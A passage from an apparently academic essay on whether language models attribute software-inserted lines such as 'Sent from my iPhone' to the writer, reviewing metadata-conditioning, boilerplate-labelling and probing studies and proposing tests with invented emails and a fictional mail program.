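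This argument would also count too many outputs as correct. A recording of rain makes certain subtitle credits likely, so a Whisper transcript containing those credits would be correct. By the same reasoning, no output of a well-calibrated model could ever be wrong. That is a reasonable way to talk about prediction, but it gives up the ordinary idea of a mistaken transcript, which is what matters to someone who needs to know what was said.

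In *Getty Images*, Stability made a legal version of the argument, submitting that users control the images through their prompts and are therefore responsible for the watermarks. The High Court of Justice rejected this because nobody wants a watermark and users do not ordinarily prompt for one. It attributed the watermarks to the training data, for which Stability was responsible. The judge contrasted them with pornographic or violent images, which users may deliberately seek. Her conclusion concerns legal responsibility and implies nothing about what the model represents. But the same distinction, between what a prompt triggers and what the user wanted, is missing from the reply about emails.

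A defender can answer more convincingly that further training changes which text is likely to follow a prompt. An assistant has learned from examples or ratings of helpful replies, and few helpful replies would include a device signature the user had not requested. After that training, accurate prediction means predicting what a good assistant would write.

This seems right, but it does not justify the signature. If the assistant should be predicting a good assistant's draft, then "Sent from my iPhone" is a poor prediction as well as a false statement. It would be faithful only to the emails that the base model learned from.

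## What changing the context can show that emission cannot

If two models emit the phone signature equally often but for different reasons, their predictions will differ when the context changes, for example when the same person writes again or says she is at another machine.

### Two models with the same rate

In the invented corpus from earlier, 20% of emails end with "Sent from my iPhone", and two small models both match that rate. In model A, 20% of writers always sign off this way and the rest never do. In model B, half of users keep the default signature, everyone sends 40% of their messages from a phone, and the phone adds the line for users who kept the default.

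Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write next-token prediction in a form that fits both models:

p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, f) · p(f | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

Here f is the source of the text. The prediction is an average over possible sources, weighted by each source's probability given the text so far. In their example the sources are Wikipedia and Reddit. In model A, f is the type of writer, and in model B it is the combination of the user's setting and device.

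Suppose a woman has sent one email that ends with the line. In model A, she must be a writer who always uses the line, so her next email will have it too. In model B, she must have kept the default, but there is only a 40% chance that she sends her next email from a phone. If her first email lacks the line, her next one can't have it in model A. In model B, the probability that she kept the default only falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375, so her next email still has a 15% chance of having the line.

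| What the model knows about the sender | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| her last email had the line | 1 | 0.40 |
| her last email lacked the line | 0 | 0.15 |
| her last email had the line, and she says she is now at a desktop computer | 1 | 0 |
| her last email had the line, and she says she is now on her phone | 1 | 1 |

If real emails followed model B, training on whole threads would soon rule out model A. In 24% of pairs of emails by the same sender, exactly one email would have the line. Model A assigns such pairs zero probability, so its log loss would be infinite.

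### Patching the writer's habit

A defender of the misattribution reading can therefore revise model A. The revised model could assume that half of writers have the habit of typing the line and do so in 40% of their emails, which matches the first three rows of the table. To account for the desktop computer, it could add a rule that these writers type the line when they are out but not at their desks. The revised model still treats the line as something people type, but it now makes the same predictions as model B for most ordinary emails.

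But patches fail in contexts that are rare in training. The rule about desks wrongly removes the line when the woman sends an email from her phone at her desk, and wrongly allows it when she uses a laptop on a train. Each error needs another patch, and training adds one only if the error is common enough to affect the loss. Model B handles both cases without a new rule because its prediction depends on the device.

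Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a similar failure in models of taxi routes. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for rides in Manhattan. The models chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the street map implied by their outputs included streets with impossible orientations, as well as flyovers above other streets, and their route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

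An artificial example in the same paper shows that a model can score well on next-step prediction without any information about the state of the game. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random still predicts a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

This supports the reply, but it is also a problem for the strong form of the faithful-modelling reading, because a model that behaves like model B in ordinary emails may be relying on patches. Failure in a rare context would not establish misattribution either, since the taxi models failed on detours without attributing anything to a writer. Evidence of misattribution would have to be a particular kind of error, such as a signature that follows the writer when it should follow the phone.

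With enough patches, model A could match model B in every context that mentions a device, and no test of where the signature appears could then distinguish them. They might still differ in what they infer about the writer from the signature. For example, a spelling mistake in it might raise the probability of mistakes elsewhere in her email under one model but not the other.

### What a stored template would do

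A context that mentions an iPhone but implies the message wasn't sent from one can distinguish the stored-template reading from both models. Suppose the woman writes, "My iPhone is broken, so I'm answering from the office computer." The probability of the signature stays the same in model A and falls to zero in model B. A template that responds to nearby words might make the signature more likely, because "iPhone" has just appeared.

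Suppose a woman's email contains the line and an unrelated man replies. Neither model has learned anything about him, so both still give the line a probability of 20% in his reply. A model that copies strings from its context would give it a higher probability. Real language models do copy from their context, so some increase would be unsurprising on any reading. But if the increase were as large for the man as for the woman, it would suggest that the model was tracking the string rather than a sender or a device.

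A defender can enlarge the template by adding cues, just as a defender of model A can add patches. Vafa and colleagues suggest a way to check such additions. If two sequences lead to the same state of the world, the same continuations should be possible after both. "I'm at my desktop computer" and "this monitor keeps flickering, so excuse the typos" both suggest that the sender is using much the same kind of machine. If only the first removes the phone signature, the model has probably learned a cue in the wording. The check is less conclusive for emails than for street maps, because the sentence about the monitor is weaker evidence about the machine.

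### Proposed tests

The tests below are proposals, and no one seems to have published results from them. They suit base models better than assistants, because an assistant may leave out signatures regardless of what it has learned about phones. The researcher would compare the probability of the signature line with the probability that the email ends without it, across many prompts that vary the names and wording.

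The simplest case is a letter dated 1890. Model B gives "Sent from my iPhone" a probability of zero there, because nobody had an iPhone. A template whose only cue is the end of a short message would still produce the signature. The test is less informative about misattribution, because a model could believe that people type the signature and also know that nobody typed it in 1890.

The result could also reflect a general weakness with old prose. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, which reproduced period style much better than a contemporary model. GPT-1914 would never emit the phone signature, but only because it had never seen one. With a modern model, a researcher would have to check whether other modern phrases appear in the letter. Their absence would prove little, because imitation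 period prose can be unconvincing in other ways. In an example from *Chronologic* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged a supposedly 1870s sentence about sleeves to be machine-written because it named no fabric or sleeve shape, not because of any single anachronism.

The old letter is more informative if a woman pastes it at the end of an email to her brother, so that the last words before any signature are her great-grandfather's. Model B still assigns the line a 20% probability, because the phone adds it whatever the email contains. Model A does the same if it attributes the line to the woman. A model that attributes the line to whoever wrote the preceding words should assign it a probability near zero.

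Two writers who share a phone make a better test of models A and B. Suppose Anna's email from the shared phone has the line and her husband Ben writes next. Model B gives the line a probability of 1 if he uses the same phone, because the setting is the same, and 0.5 if he uses his own. In model A his habits are his own, so the probability is 0.2 on either phone. If couples pick up each other's habits, this should have the same effect whichever phone he uses. A template that copied Anna's line would not distinguish the phones either.

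The phone signature is an imperfect test because models have read so much about it. A researcher could avoid this by inventing a mail program, say Quillby, and an unlikely line, "Please mind the heron." The prompt is an archive in which Ines has sent several emails from Quillby, all ending with the line. The archive has one of two introductions. In one, Quillby adds the line to every message its users send. In the other, Quillby adds nothing and Ines types the line herself. Then either Ines or Omar, who has never used the line, sends another email.

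| Next email | Line expected if Quillby adds it | Line expected if Ines types it |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, still using Quillby | yes | yes |
| Ines, after leaving Quillby | no | yes |
| Omar, after joining Quillby | yes | no |
| Omar, using another program | no | no |

The middle two rows matter most. Let g be the log-odds of the line, ln(p / (1 − p)), with a subscript for the version of the introduction. A single score for the test is

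S = [g_program(Omar joins) − g_program(Ines leaves)] − [g_typed(Omar joins) − g_typed(Ines leaves)].

If a model gives the line a probability of 90% wherever the table has "yes" and 10% wherever it has "no", S is about 8.8. If the introduction makes no difference, S is zero, and the values of the two brackets indicate the reason. Both are strongly negative if the model treats the line as Ines's habit in both versions, and both are near zero if it copies the line regardless of who is writing.

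Ines can later return to Quillby. If the program adds the line, the line should come back, even though her most recent emails lack it. This makes it harder for a model to pass by repeating whatever Ines did last.

A serious objection is that the introduction works like an instruction. A model may follow a rule about Quillby when the prompt states it, and still treat the iPhone signature as something people type. Passing would show that the model can use the distinction, but not that it does so with ordinary emails. Removing the introduction and naming the mail program in each email's header would make the model work out the pattern, but it could then pass by learning that one header goes with one string, without representing the program as the source of the line.

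A more direct test for misattribution would put a spelling mistake in Quillby's line, as in "Please mind teh heron", and measure the probability of other misspellings in the body of Ines's next email. The mistake is some evidence that Ines types carelessly, but only if she typed it herself. A model that separates her words from the program's should therefore raise the probability only in the version where she types the line. If the probability rises equally in both versions, the model may be inferring her habits from words she did not choose, which is misattribution as defined here. But the model may also be treating one mistake as a sign of a badly spelled document, so the test needs a further comparison in which the mistake appears in somebody else's email.

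### Training with the source in front of the text

No one appears to have tested signatures this way, but several studies show that models use information about where a document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They calculated the loss only on the text, so the model was not trained to predict the domain name. They used plain documents for the last 10% so that the model would also work without domain names.

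The experiments used models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens and tested on ten tasks without source labels in the prompts. The model trained with domain names averaged 56.7, compared with 55.7 for standard training. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

| Label before each training document | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 55.7 |
| last part of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 |
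| domain name | 56.7 |
| random code for each domain | 56.7 |
| short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

The random codes did as well as real names, so for this purpose it was evidently enough to tell the model which documents belonged together. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

Labels also affected the finished model's scores. On commonsense questions, without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 60.9 when a trivia site's address came before the question and 53.6 when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Adding a made-up address for each task, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a science quiz, raised its average from 56.7 to 57.2, but raised the standard model's average by only 0.1.

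Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the benefit of the two-stage method, perhaps because they used different data, models and evaluation software. They did find a benefit from mixing documents with and without full web addresses throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, their 1.5-billion-parameter model matched one trained the standard way on 100 billion. The benefit appeared when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7) but almost disappeared without them (46.9 against 46.7). Labels for quality, topic or format did not speed up training.

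*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then showed that the label's level of detail mattered. A quality score with at least ten times as many steps gave about the same saving as web addresses. The domain and the rest of the address each seemed to help, and the full address did better than either.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) investigated why prompt length matters. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars and trained some models with labels that fully or partly identified the grammar. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether its completion was grammatical.

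| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 83.0% |

The model trained without labels had learned to infer something about the grammar from a few symbols, while the fully labelled model depended on its labels. This bears on the premise that training text doesn't mark its sources, because here the lack of labels made it useful for the model to learn to recognise them. But each string came from a single grammar, so the experiment had no equivalent of a program adding a line to someone else's text.

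The premise is also becoming less true of some corpora. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting a readable label before each training example, with its content type, language, domain and source. Such a label can identify a document as a web page from a certain site, but it doesn't mark which line the site's template added.

### Changing only the stated source

The published study closest to the proposed tests keeps a question the same and changes the stated country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted a switch when the model scored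 the right answer above the other country's answer both times.

| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Both columns are for prompts that stated the country, so the difference comes from training. It is small, and without repeated training runs it is hard to tell how much of it is chance. Even the best model failed to switch in about three quarters of the pairs, although the prompt stated the country. A model of this size might therefore fail the Quillby test because it makes poor use of context rather than because it misattributes the line. A researcher would need to include an easy comparison, such as whether the model changes the sender's city when she says she has moved.

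### Why sensitivity to source is not enough

These experiments make a very simple stored-template account less plausible as a general description of language models, since the same words can lead to different continuations under different sources. They do not show that a model separates a writer from software, because a web address stands for many things at once. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, it can reveal both the country and the news outlet, which probably explains why the address alone gave most of the benefit in their study. The same address also goes with an outlet's reporters, subjects, house style and page template.

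In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, adding a web address to the prompt changed the subject, tone and site name in the model's continuations together. After "Paris is known for", a model given the address of a medical news site wrote about "150 years of medical excellence". With Reddit's address, it became chattier and mentioned a community called "REDdit". The researchers had amplified the effect of the address. *Beyond URLs* reports that including web addresses in training also made it easier to identify, from the model's internal activations, which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article. So labels that identify pages can also affect how a model represents writing style.

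A model could therefore have one representation for each site and use it to predict everything on the page. Given a newspaper's address, it would predict a certain kind of sentence and a certain copyright line. Such a model would be sensitive to source, but it would treat the whole page as one source, without separating the reporter from the template. The random codes in the study by Gao and colleagues fit this possibility well, since they indicated only which documents shared a domain.

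The model needs to represent the reporter and the template so that one can change without the other. When a reporter moves to another newspaper, the model should keep most of her style but drop the old copyright line. With 200 reporters and 50 sites, there are 10,000 possible combinations. A model that stores what each combination looks like needs training examples of all 10,000, while one that learns about reporters and templates separately needs only 250 descriptions.

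This suggests another test, which nobody seems to have run. A researcher could train a small model on articles with bylines and footers, leaving out some combinations of reporter and site, and then ask it to continue an article under one of the missing combinations. If it continued in the reporter's style and ended with that site's footer, it would have combined what it had learned about each. House style would complicate the result, because editors change a reporter's sentences to fit it. The model might also have learned only that bylines predict sentences and site addresses predict footers, without representing the reporter as someone who writes or the template as something that inserts text.

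## Asking models to label signatures and footers

Asking a model about inserted text is much easier than inferring its view from what it writes next. In prompted labelling, someone shows the model a document and asks which parts are boilerplate, or which parts software added. If the model answers that the mail app added "Sent from my iPhone", it seems unreasonable to insist that the model attributes the line to the sender. The answer also seems to count against the stored-template reading, since a model that represented nothing about a line's source should be unable to name that source.

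Language models are good enough at related tasks that researchers use them to clean training corpora. Most of the evidence comes from that work, which was meant to improve training data rather than to study how models understand authorship.

### Line labels for FineWeb

Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI assistant, label the lines of 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a corpus already processed with Trafilatura and a set of heuristic filters. Each prompt contained up to 15 consecutive lines, so the model saw every line in context. It could mark a line "Clean" or give a short label for what was wrong with it. The model invented these labels as it went along, and later prompts included the growing list in shuffled order.

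GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines and marked 83% of them clean. For the rest it invented 547 labels, 142 of which it used only once. The researchers thought many of the lines with one-off labels looked fine, so they reclassified all such lines as clean. They did the same with any other label that mostly covered good text, which left 382 labels. OpenAI's o1-preview then sorted these into broader groups, and the researchers corrected its omissions and duplicates. This produced nine classes, including "Clean".

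| Class | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 283,267 | 86.24% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 13,150 | 4.00% |
| Bibliographical and citation references | 8,768 | 2.67% |
| Promotional and spam content | 7,339 | 2.23% |
| Contact and identification information | 3,898 | 1.19% |
| Navigation and interface elements | 3,327 | 1.01% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 3,298 | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative content | 2,992 | 0.91% |
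| Offensive or inappropriate content | 2,433 | 0.74% |

Two people then checked the labels on 726 lines from 50 documents. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.79 for one and 0.60 for the other. On the simpler question of whether a line was clean, kappa was 0.78 and 0.67, respectively. These figures are respectable, but probably higher than they would have been if the annotators hadn't seen the model's label before giving their own.

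To apply the labels more widely, Henriksson and colleagues trained a small classifier on them and scored every line in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. Dropping lines that scored below 0.5 shrank the sample by 8%, and dropping those below 0.9 shrank it by 25%. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, then tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. With either filter, the models ended at an average score of 0.31 and matched the best score from the unfiltered sample about 6,000 steps sooner, which is 32% fewer steps.

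The paper puts the final advantage at 0.1 points, which looks like an error, because on the same scale the unfiltered model would have scored 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four endings. The researchers also didn't compare this filtering with removing lines at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the right ones.

### Extracting the main content

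Newer systems label whole blocks of a page. In *Dripper*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) prompted three large models to mark each block "main" or "other", then compared the resulting text with what human annotators had selected on 7,809 pages. All three scored about 0.9. The researchers trained Dripper itself, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on nearly a million pages that DeepSeek-V3.2 had labelled. *AICC* (2025) describes using a classifier of the same size to build a 7.3-trillion-token corpus.

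In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) found that Dripper came second to his own system, which mostly uses rules, on his benchmark of seven page types. The table gives F1 scores from both studies.

| System | Pages from Liu and colleagues | Foley's development pages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.910 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.902 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.898 | not tested |
| Dripper (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.878 | 0.827 |
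| ReaderLM-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.228 | 0.741 |
| Foley's system | not tested | 0.859 |
| Trafilatura | 0.640 | 0.791 |
| Resiliparse | 0.629 | 0.797 |

The columns are not comparable. Liu and colleagues counted matching runs of five words, while Foley counted single words in any order, which may explain part of ReaderLM-v2's large improvement. Each study is also somewhat biased towards its own system. Foley tuned his on these same 1,497 pages, and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, drafted and reviewed his reference answers before a person checked them.

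On Foley's pages, Dripper scored 0.93 on articles, 0.79 on forums and only 0.51 on "collections", which are mostly grids of products. It is hard to say what the main content of a product grid is, so the low score may be due as much to an unclear task as to a weak model.

Dripper's input also keeps the HTML class names, which language models rarely get in training, so Dripper can learn to reject a block whose class is "footer" without learning how footers read. The 0.6-billion-parameter model in *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) receives only the page's visible text, with numbered lines. It lists the lines to remove, then chooses whether to keep, edit, delete or rewrite the rest. Its output matched that of its three teacher models with an F1 of 89.3 out of 100. Wording and position are therefore enough to find most of the boilerplate on a page, at least for a model trained on over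 a million labelled examples.

Yu and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data from their full method, and it averaged 0.273 on 22 tasks. When they skipped the extraction step, which removed these lines, the average was 0.228.

### Low quality, boilerplate and inserted text

A model can do all of this without judging who put a line on the page. Henriksson and colleagues define high-quality text as continuous English that a person wrote and that belongs to the page's main content. This definition excludes bibliographies and computer code, even though people type them. References and offensive remarks, which people usually type, make up a quarter of the lines outside the high-quality class. Navigation, metadata and legal text, which probably include most software-inserted lines, make up about a fifth.

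Fluent template prose causes the opposite problem. The family-crest questions on the genealogy site are in good English, so a model screening for low quality has no basis for rejecting them.

Liu and colleagues come closer to the right question because their annotators counted human-generated content as main and excluded automatic metadata such as usernames and timestamps. But the annotators also considered whether text belonged with the article, so they included tables of contents, which software often generates, and excluded copyright footers. The prompt for the automatic labels contains many such rules, along with an instruction to choose "other" when in doubt. A model that applies these rules well can follow a detailed description of boilerplate, but it may not be able to draw the distinction without one.

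A researcher could easily meet this objection in a new study by asking models which lines a program inserted, and by using documents whose history she knows, such as emails she sent herself from different devices. She would need to leave out cases where authorship is unclear, such as a default signature that the sender kept as an excuse for typos.

### A distinction learned in later training

An assistant may have learned to label boilerplate from examples of that task. If so, its answers are weak evidence about the base model, which learned to produce footers before that training.

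The small models show that training on labelled pages works. Dripper's score rose from 0.788 with 2,000 labelled pages to 0.878 with 986,000. Even with 2,000 pages, a tiny amount of training, it beat the best rule-based extractor in the same study, which scored 0.714. Perhaps the model could already nearly make the distinction and needed the examples mainly to learn what the researchers wanted. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues don't report a score without any labelled pages, and the class names in the HTML make the task easier.

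It would also be wrong to dismiss a distinction because the model learned it late in training. When someone complains that an assistant added a footer to her email naming a phone she doesn't own, her complaint is about how the assistant behaves now. The origin of the distinction matters for claims about what next-token prediction teaches, and those claims must be tested on a base model.

### The label as predicted text

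On the simulator view, a label is also generated text. The prompt sets up an annotator, and the model predicts what that annotator would write. The label "Added by the mail app" is then the annotator's opinion, just as a claim to have typed the signature would be the sender's. With a different prompt, the same model could presumably imitate an annotator who believes that people type "Sent from my iPhone" themselves.

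This means we can't infer a belief from a label. But to predict how a competent annotator would label unfamiliar emails, the model has to pick out the right lines, so it must have some way of telling them apart. To imitate both annotators consistently, it would also have to keep track of how their opinions differ, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is only following a template.

The qualification about unfamiliar emails matters because many web pages explain where the iPhone signature comes from. A model may only associate that line with the phrase "automatic signature", in which case the label is itself a stored template. A correct label for a line that nobody has written about would be better evidence.

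### Knowledge that a model has but may not use

The most serious difficulty is that a model may answer a question correctly and then make no use of the answer when it writes. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found evidence of such a gap in grammar. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. In the direct test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences:

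Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

In the prompted test, the model was asked which of two sentences was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and was scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Models did well on both tests, but agreement between a model's two sets of choices was low (kappa of about 0.25), so a model often got different pairs wrong on each test.

The researchers then tested whether a model's answers were at least especially informative about its own probabilities, by comparing each model with very similar ones, including copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from this similarity. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge behind the answers is real but differs from what models use to assign probabilities to text.

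If the same holds for signatures, GPT-4o mini's labels are poor evidence about what happens when a model ends an email. But grammar is a different subject, and nobody seems to have made this comparison for inserted text.

Prompting is also not always a worse measure than comparing probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether 17 models understand emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a sensible answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Every model did better than chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two answers. Small models did badly when he asked them to choose, a weakness that *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) had already reported. But the larger Gemma 4 models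 did much better when asked to choose than when he compared probabilities.

Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write emphatic capitals without a reason, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between their probabilities is noisy. When he marked emphasis with random symbols, which are even more unusual, probabilities lost more accuracy than forced choices did. Device signatures may be similar. An assistant trained to leave them out of its drafts gives them a low probability everywhere, but asking it about them could reveal a distinction that its drafts don't show. Pasternak compares the two methods to production and comprehension, and thinks both may measure something real.

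Some disagreement between a model's labels and the text it generates is desirable. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a model judging answers should accept an uncommon term for a heart attack, while a model generating text should mostly produce the common one. In the same way, on the faithful-modelling reading, a model that labels a signature as added by the phone should still put it at the end of a fifth of its emails.

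The gap between how well a model labels text and how well it writes may depend on the model. *UQ* (2025) reports that, on hard questions, the ability to check answers grows faster than the ability to produce them. So if a newer model labels signatures and footers more accurately, that doesn't imply that it also writes with a better grasp of who typed what.

### Detecting boilerplate without asking

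An older method uses a language model to find boilerplate without putting any question to it. Fernández-Pichel, Prada-Corral and colleagues (2022), in *An Unsupervised Perplexity-Based Method for Boilerplate Removal*, score each sentence by its perplexity, which for a sentence of n words is

2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | preceding words)).

If a model gives every word a probability of one in 100, the perplexity is 100. The method deletes sentences whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. In the paper's illustration, the threshold is 1,000, so the method keeps the opening of a sentence about treating croup, which scores 684, and deletes a run of menu words beginning "BODY SECTION News Login", which scores 1,689.

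The models predicted each word from the one or two before it, using counts from collections of edited text such as the British National Corpus. The best thresholds were 8,000 and 10,000. On 625 web pages, the output was 79.8% similar to versions people had cleaned by hand, compared with 76.2% for jusText.

Perplexity scoring avoids the worry about elicited knowledge, since the score comes directly from the model's predictions. But the score measures how far a sentence departs from edited prose, so filtering by it can delete a badly typed sentence along with a menu. It also works only because the reference text contains little boilerplate. Work on the British National Corpus began in 1991, long before the iPhone, so a model trained on it should assign the phone signature a very high perplexity. If a web-trained model gives the five-token line a probability of 20% at the end of an email, the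 line's perplexity is 0.2^(−1/5), or about 1.4, which makes it one of the most predictable sentences in the email. The score depends on the model's training text and doesn't indicate who typed the line in either case.

### A better labelling test

A better study would start with a base model and teach it as little as possible. The prompt could contain eight short documents with "typed" or "added" after each line, followed by a ninth for the model to label. A few examples can still teach the model something, but they probably do more to show which distinction the researcher means. The examples should not include device signatures, or the model could copy the answer. They should also separate a line's source from its frequency, as in these invented lines.

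| | Typed by the writer | Added by software |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs in many documents | Kind regards | Sent from my iPhone |
| Rarely or never recurs | Priya has locked herself out again. | Posted 9 March 2016, 14:07:32, by priya_k |

If software inserted half of the boilerplate lines, a model that labels all of them as inserted gets half right, which is no better than chance. Some documents should contain no inserted lines, because asking which lines software added suggests that there are some. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists a related error, accepting a false statement that a user has proposed, among models' failures to verify facts.

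The second part of the study would use minimal pairs, in which the same line comes once from a mail client and once from a person who types it as a joke. For example, researchers could tell the model that Dana's phone adds a line to every email, that her laptop adds nothing, and that she often jokes with Lee, who sits opposite her. They would then show it an email to Lee that ends with "Sent from my iPhone", changing only one word between the two prompts, so that Dana is writing on her phone in one and on her laptop in the other. On the laptop Dana must have typed the line herself, as Bosker did on her MacBook, but the model would have to infer this.

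Let a be the log-odds that the model answers "added" when asked about the last line. The label score is

L = a(phone) − a(laptop).

A model that recognises the words but ignores the circumstances has an L of zero, however confidently it labels the line. Pasternak's controls would be useful here. He presented each pair of options in both orders, in case a model prefers the first, and repeated every item without its context to see how often the model could guess correctly.

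The same emails can also show whether the model uses the distinction. This time the researcher asks nothing and has the model continue with Lee's reply. "Very funny" makes more sense if Dana typed the line, while "See you at one" makes sense either way. If r is the log-odds of the first reply against the second, the use score is

U = r(laptop) − r(phone).

Suppose a model answers "added" 90% of the time for the phone and 20% for the laptop, but gives "Very funny" the same probability in both cases. L is then about 3.6 and U is zero. The model can identify where the line came from when asked, but does not use this when predicting Lee. Small models might have a positive U and an L near zero, because they answer direct questions poorly.

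U could also be positive merely because the model has learned that people joke when a laptop and an iPhone appear together. Replacing the phone and its signature with the invented program Quillby and its line about the heron would help to rule this out. Across many such pairs, the researcher could then test, as Song and colleagues did, whether a model's labels predict its own replies better than those of a near-identical model. If they did not, the labels would be evidence about what such models can work out in general, and she would need another method, such as probing the model's activations, to find out what this one uses.

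## Looking for provenance inside the model

A researcher can examine what a model computes while it reads a line, instead of asking it who added the line. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use in processing that token and the ones after it. If the model separates the writer's words from the software's, some pattern in these numbers should differ between the two, whatever the model would answer when asked.

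No one appears to have published a search for that pattern. Researchers have looked for related patterns, such as one that indicates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and their results suggest what a search for provenance would have to rule out.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 emails and knows which lines software inserted. She runs each email through the model and records the activations of one layer at the last token of every line. This gives her a vector h for each line, typically with a few thousand numbers in it. She labels each vector "inserted" or "typed" and fits a small classifier, the probe, which estimates

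p(inserted | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w holds one weight for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 2, the probe gives a probability of 88%. Training the probe adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along w raises the probability the probe gives that software inserted the line.

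She then tests the probe on emails she held back. If typed and inserted lines are equally common there, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. She has to put every copy of a line in the same set, because a probe fitted on "Sent from my iPhone" can classify that line correctly later just by matching the string.

The choice of token to probe also matters. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. A probe at the end of the signature can show whether the model represents the signature as an inserted line. At the end of the message, just before the signature, a probe can only show whether the model predicts an inserted line, but that prediction is what matters for whether the model emits one.

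### What high accuracy can hide

A flexible enough probe can learn a labelling with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using ELMo, an early language model, and probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that never changes. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

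| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe's hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by over 21 points on the random one, which is a good reason to use a linear probe. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

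*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because they give each word one label and so reward pure memorisation, whereas real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests in the paper had suggested that the probe was highly selective. It questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe's own ability to learn.

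Probes for signatures have a more serious limitation. A control task can reveal that a probe has memorised words, but a highly selective probe may still respond to something that merely accompanies a signature, such as a formal style or a place at the bottom of the page. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore seems to go too far when it describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

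Signatures and footers come last in emails, so a probe for inserted text needs a separate control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes one for a similar problem. The researchers used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly, and early states tended to help more than late ones. To check that the probes weren't just detecting position, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and fitted new probes. The original probes outperformed the new ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. The equivalent control for emails is to shuffle the labels "typed" and "inserted" among last lines only.

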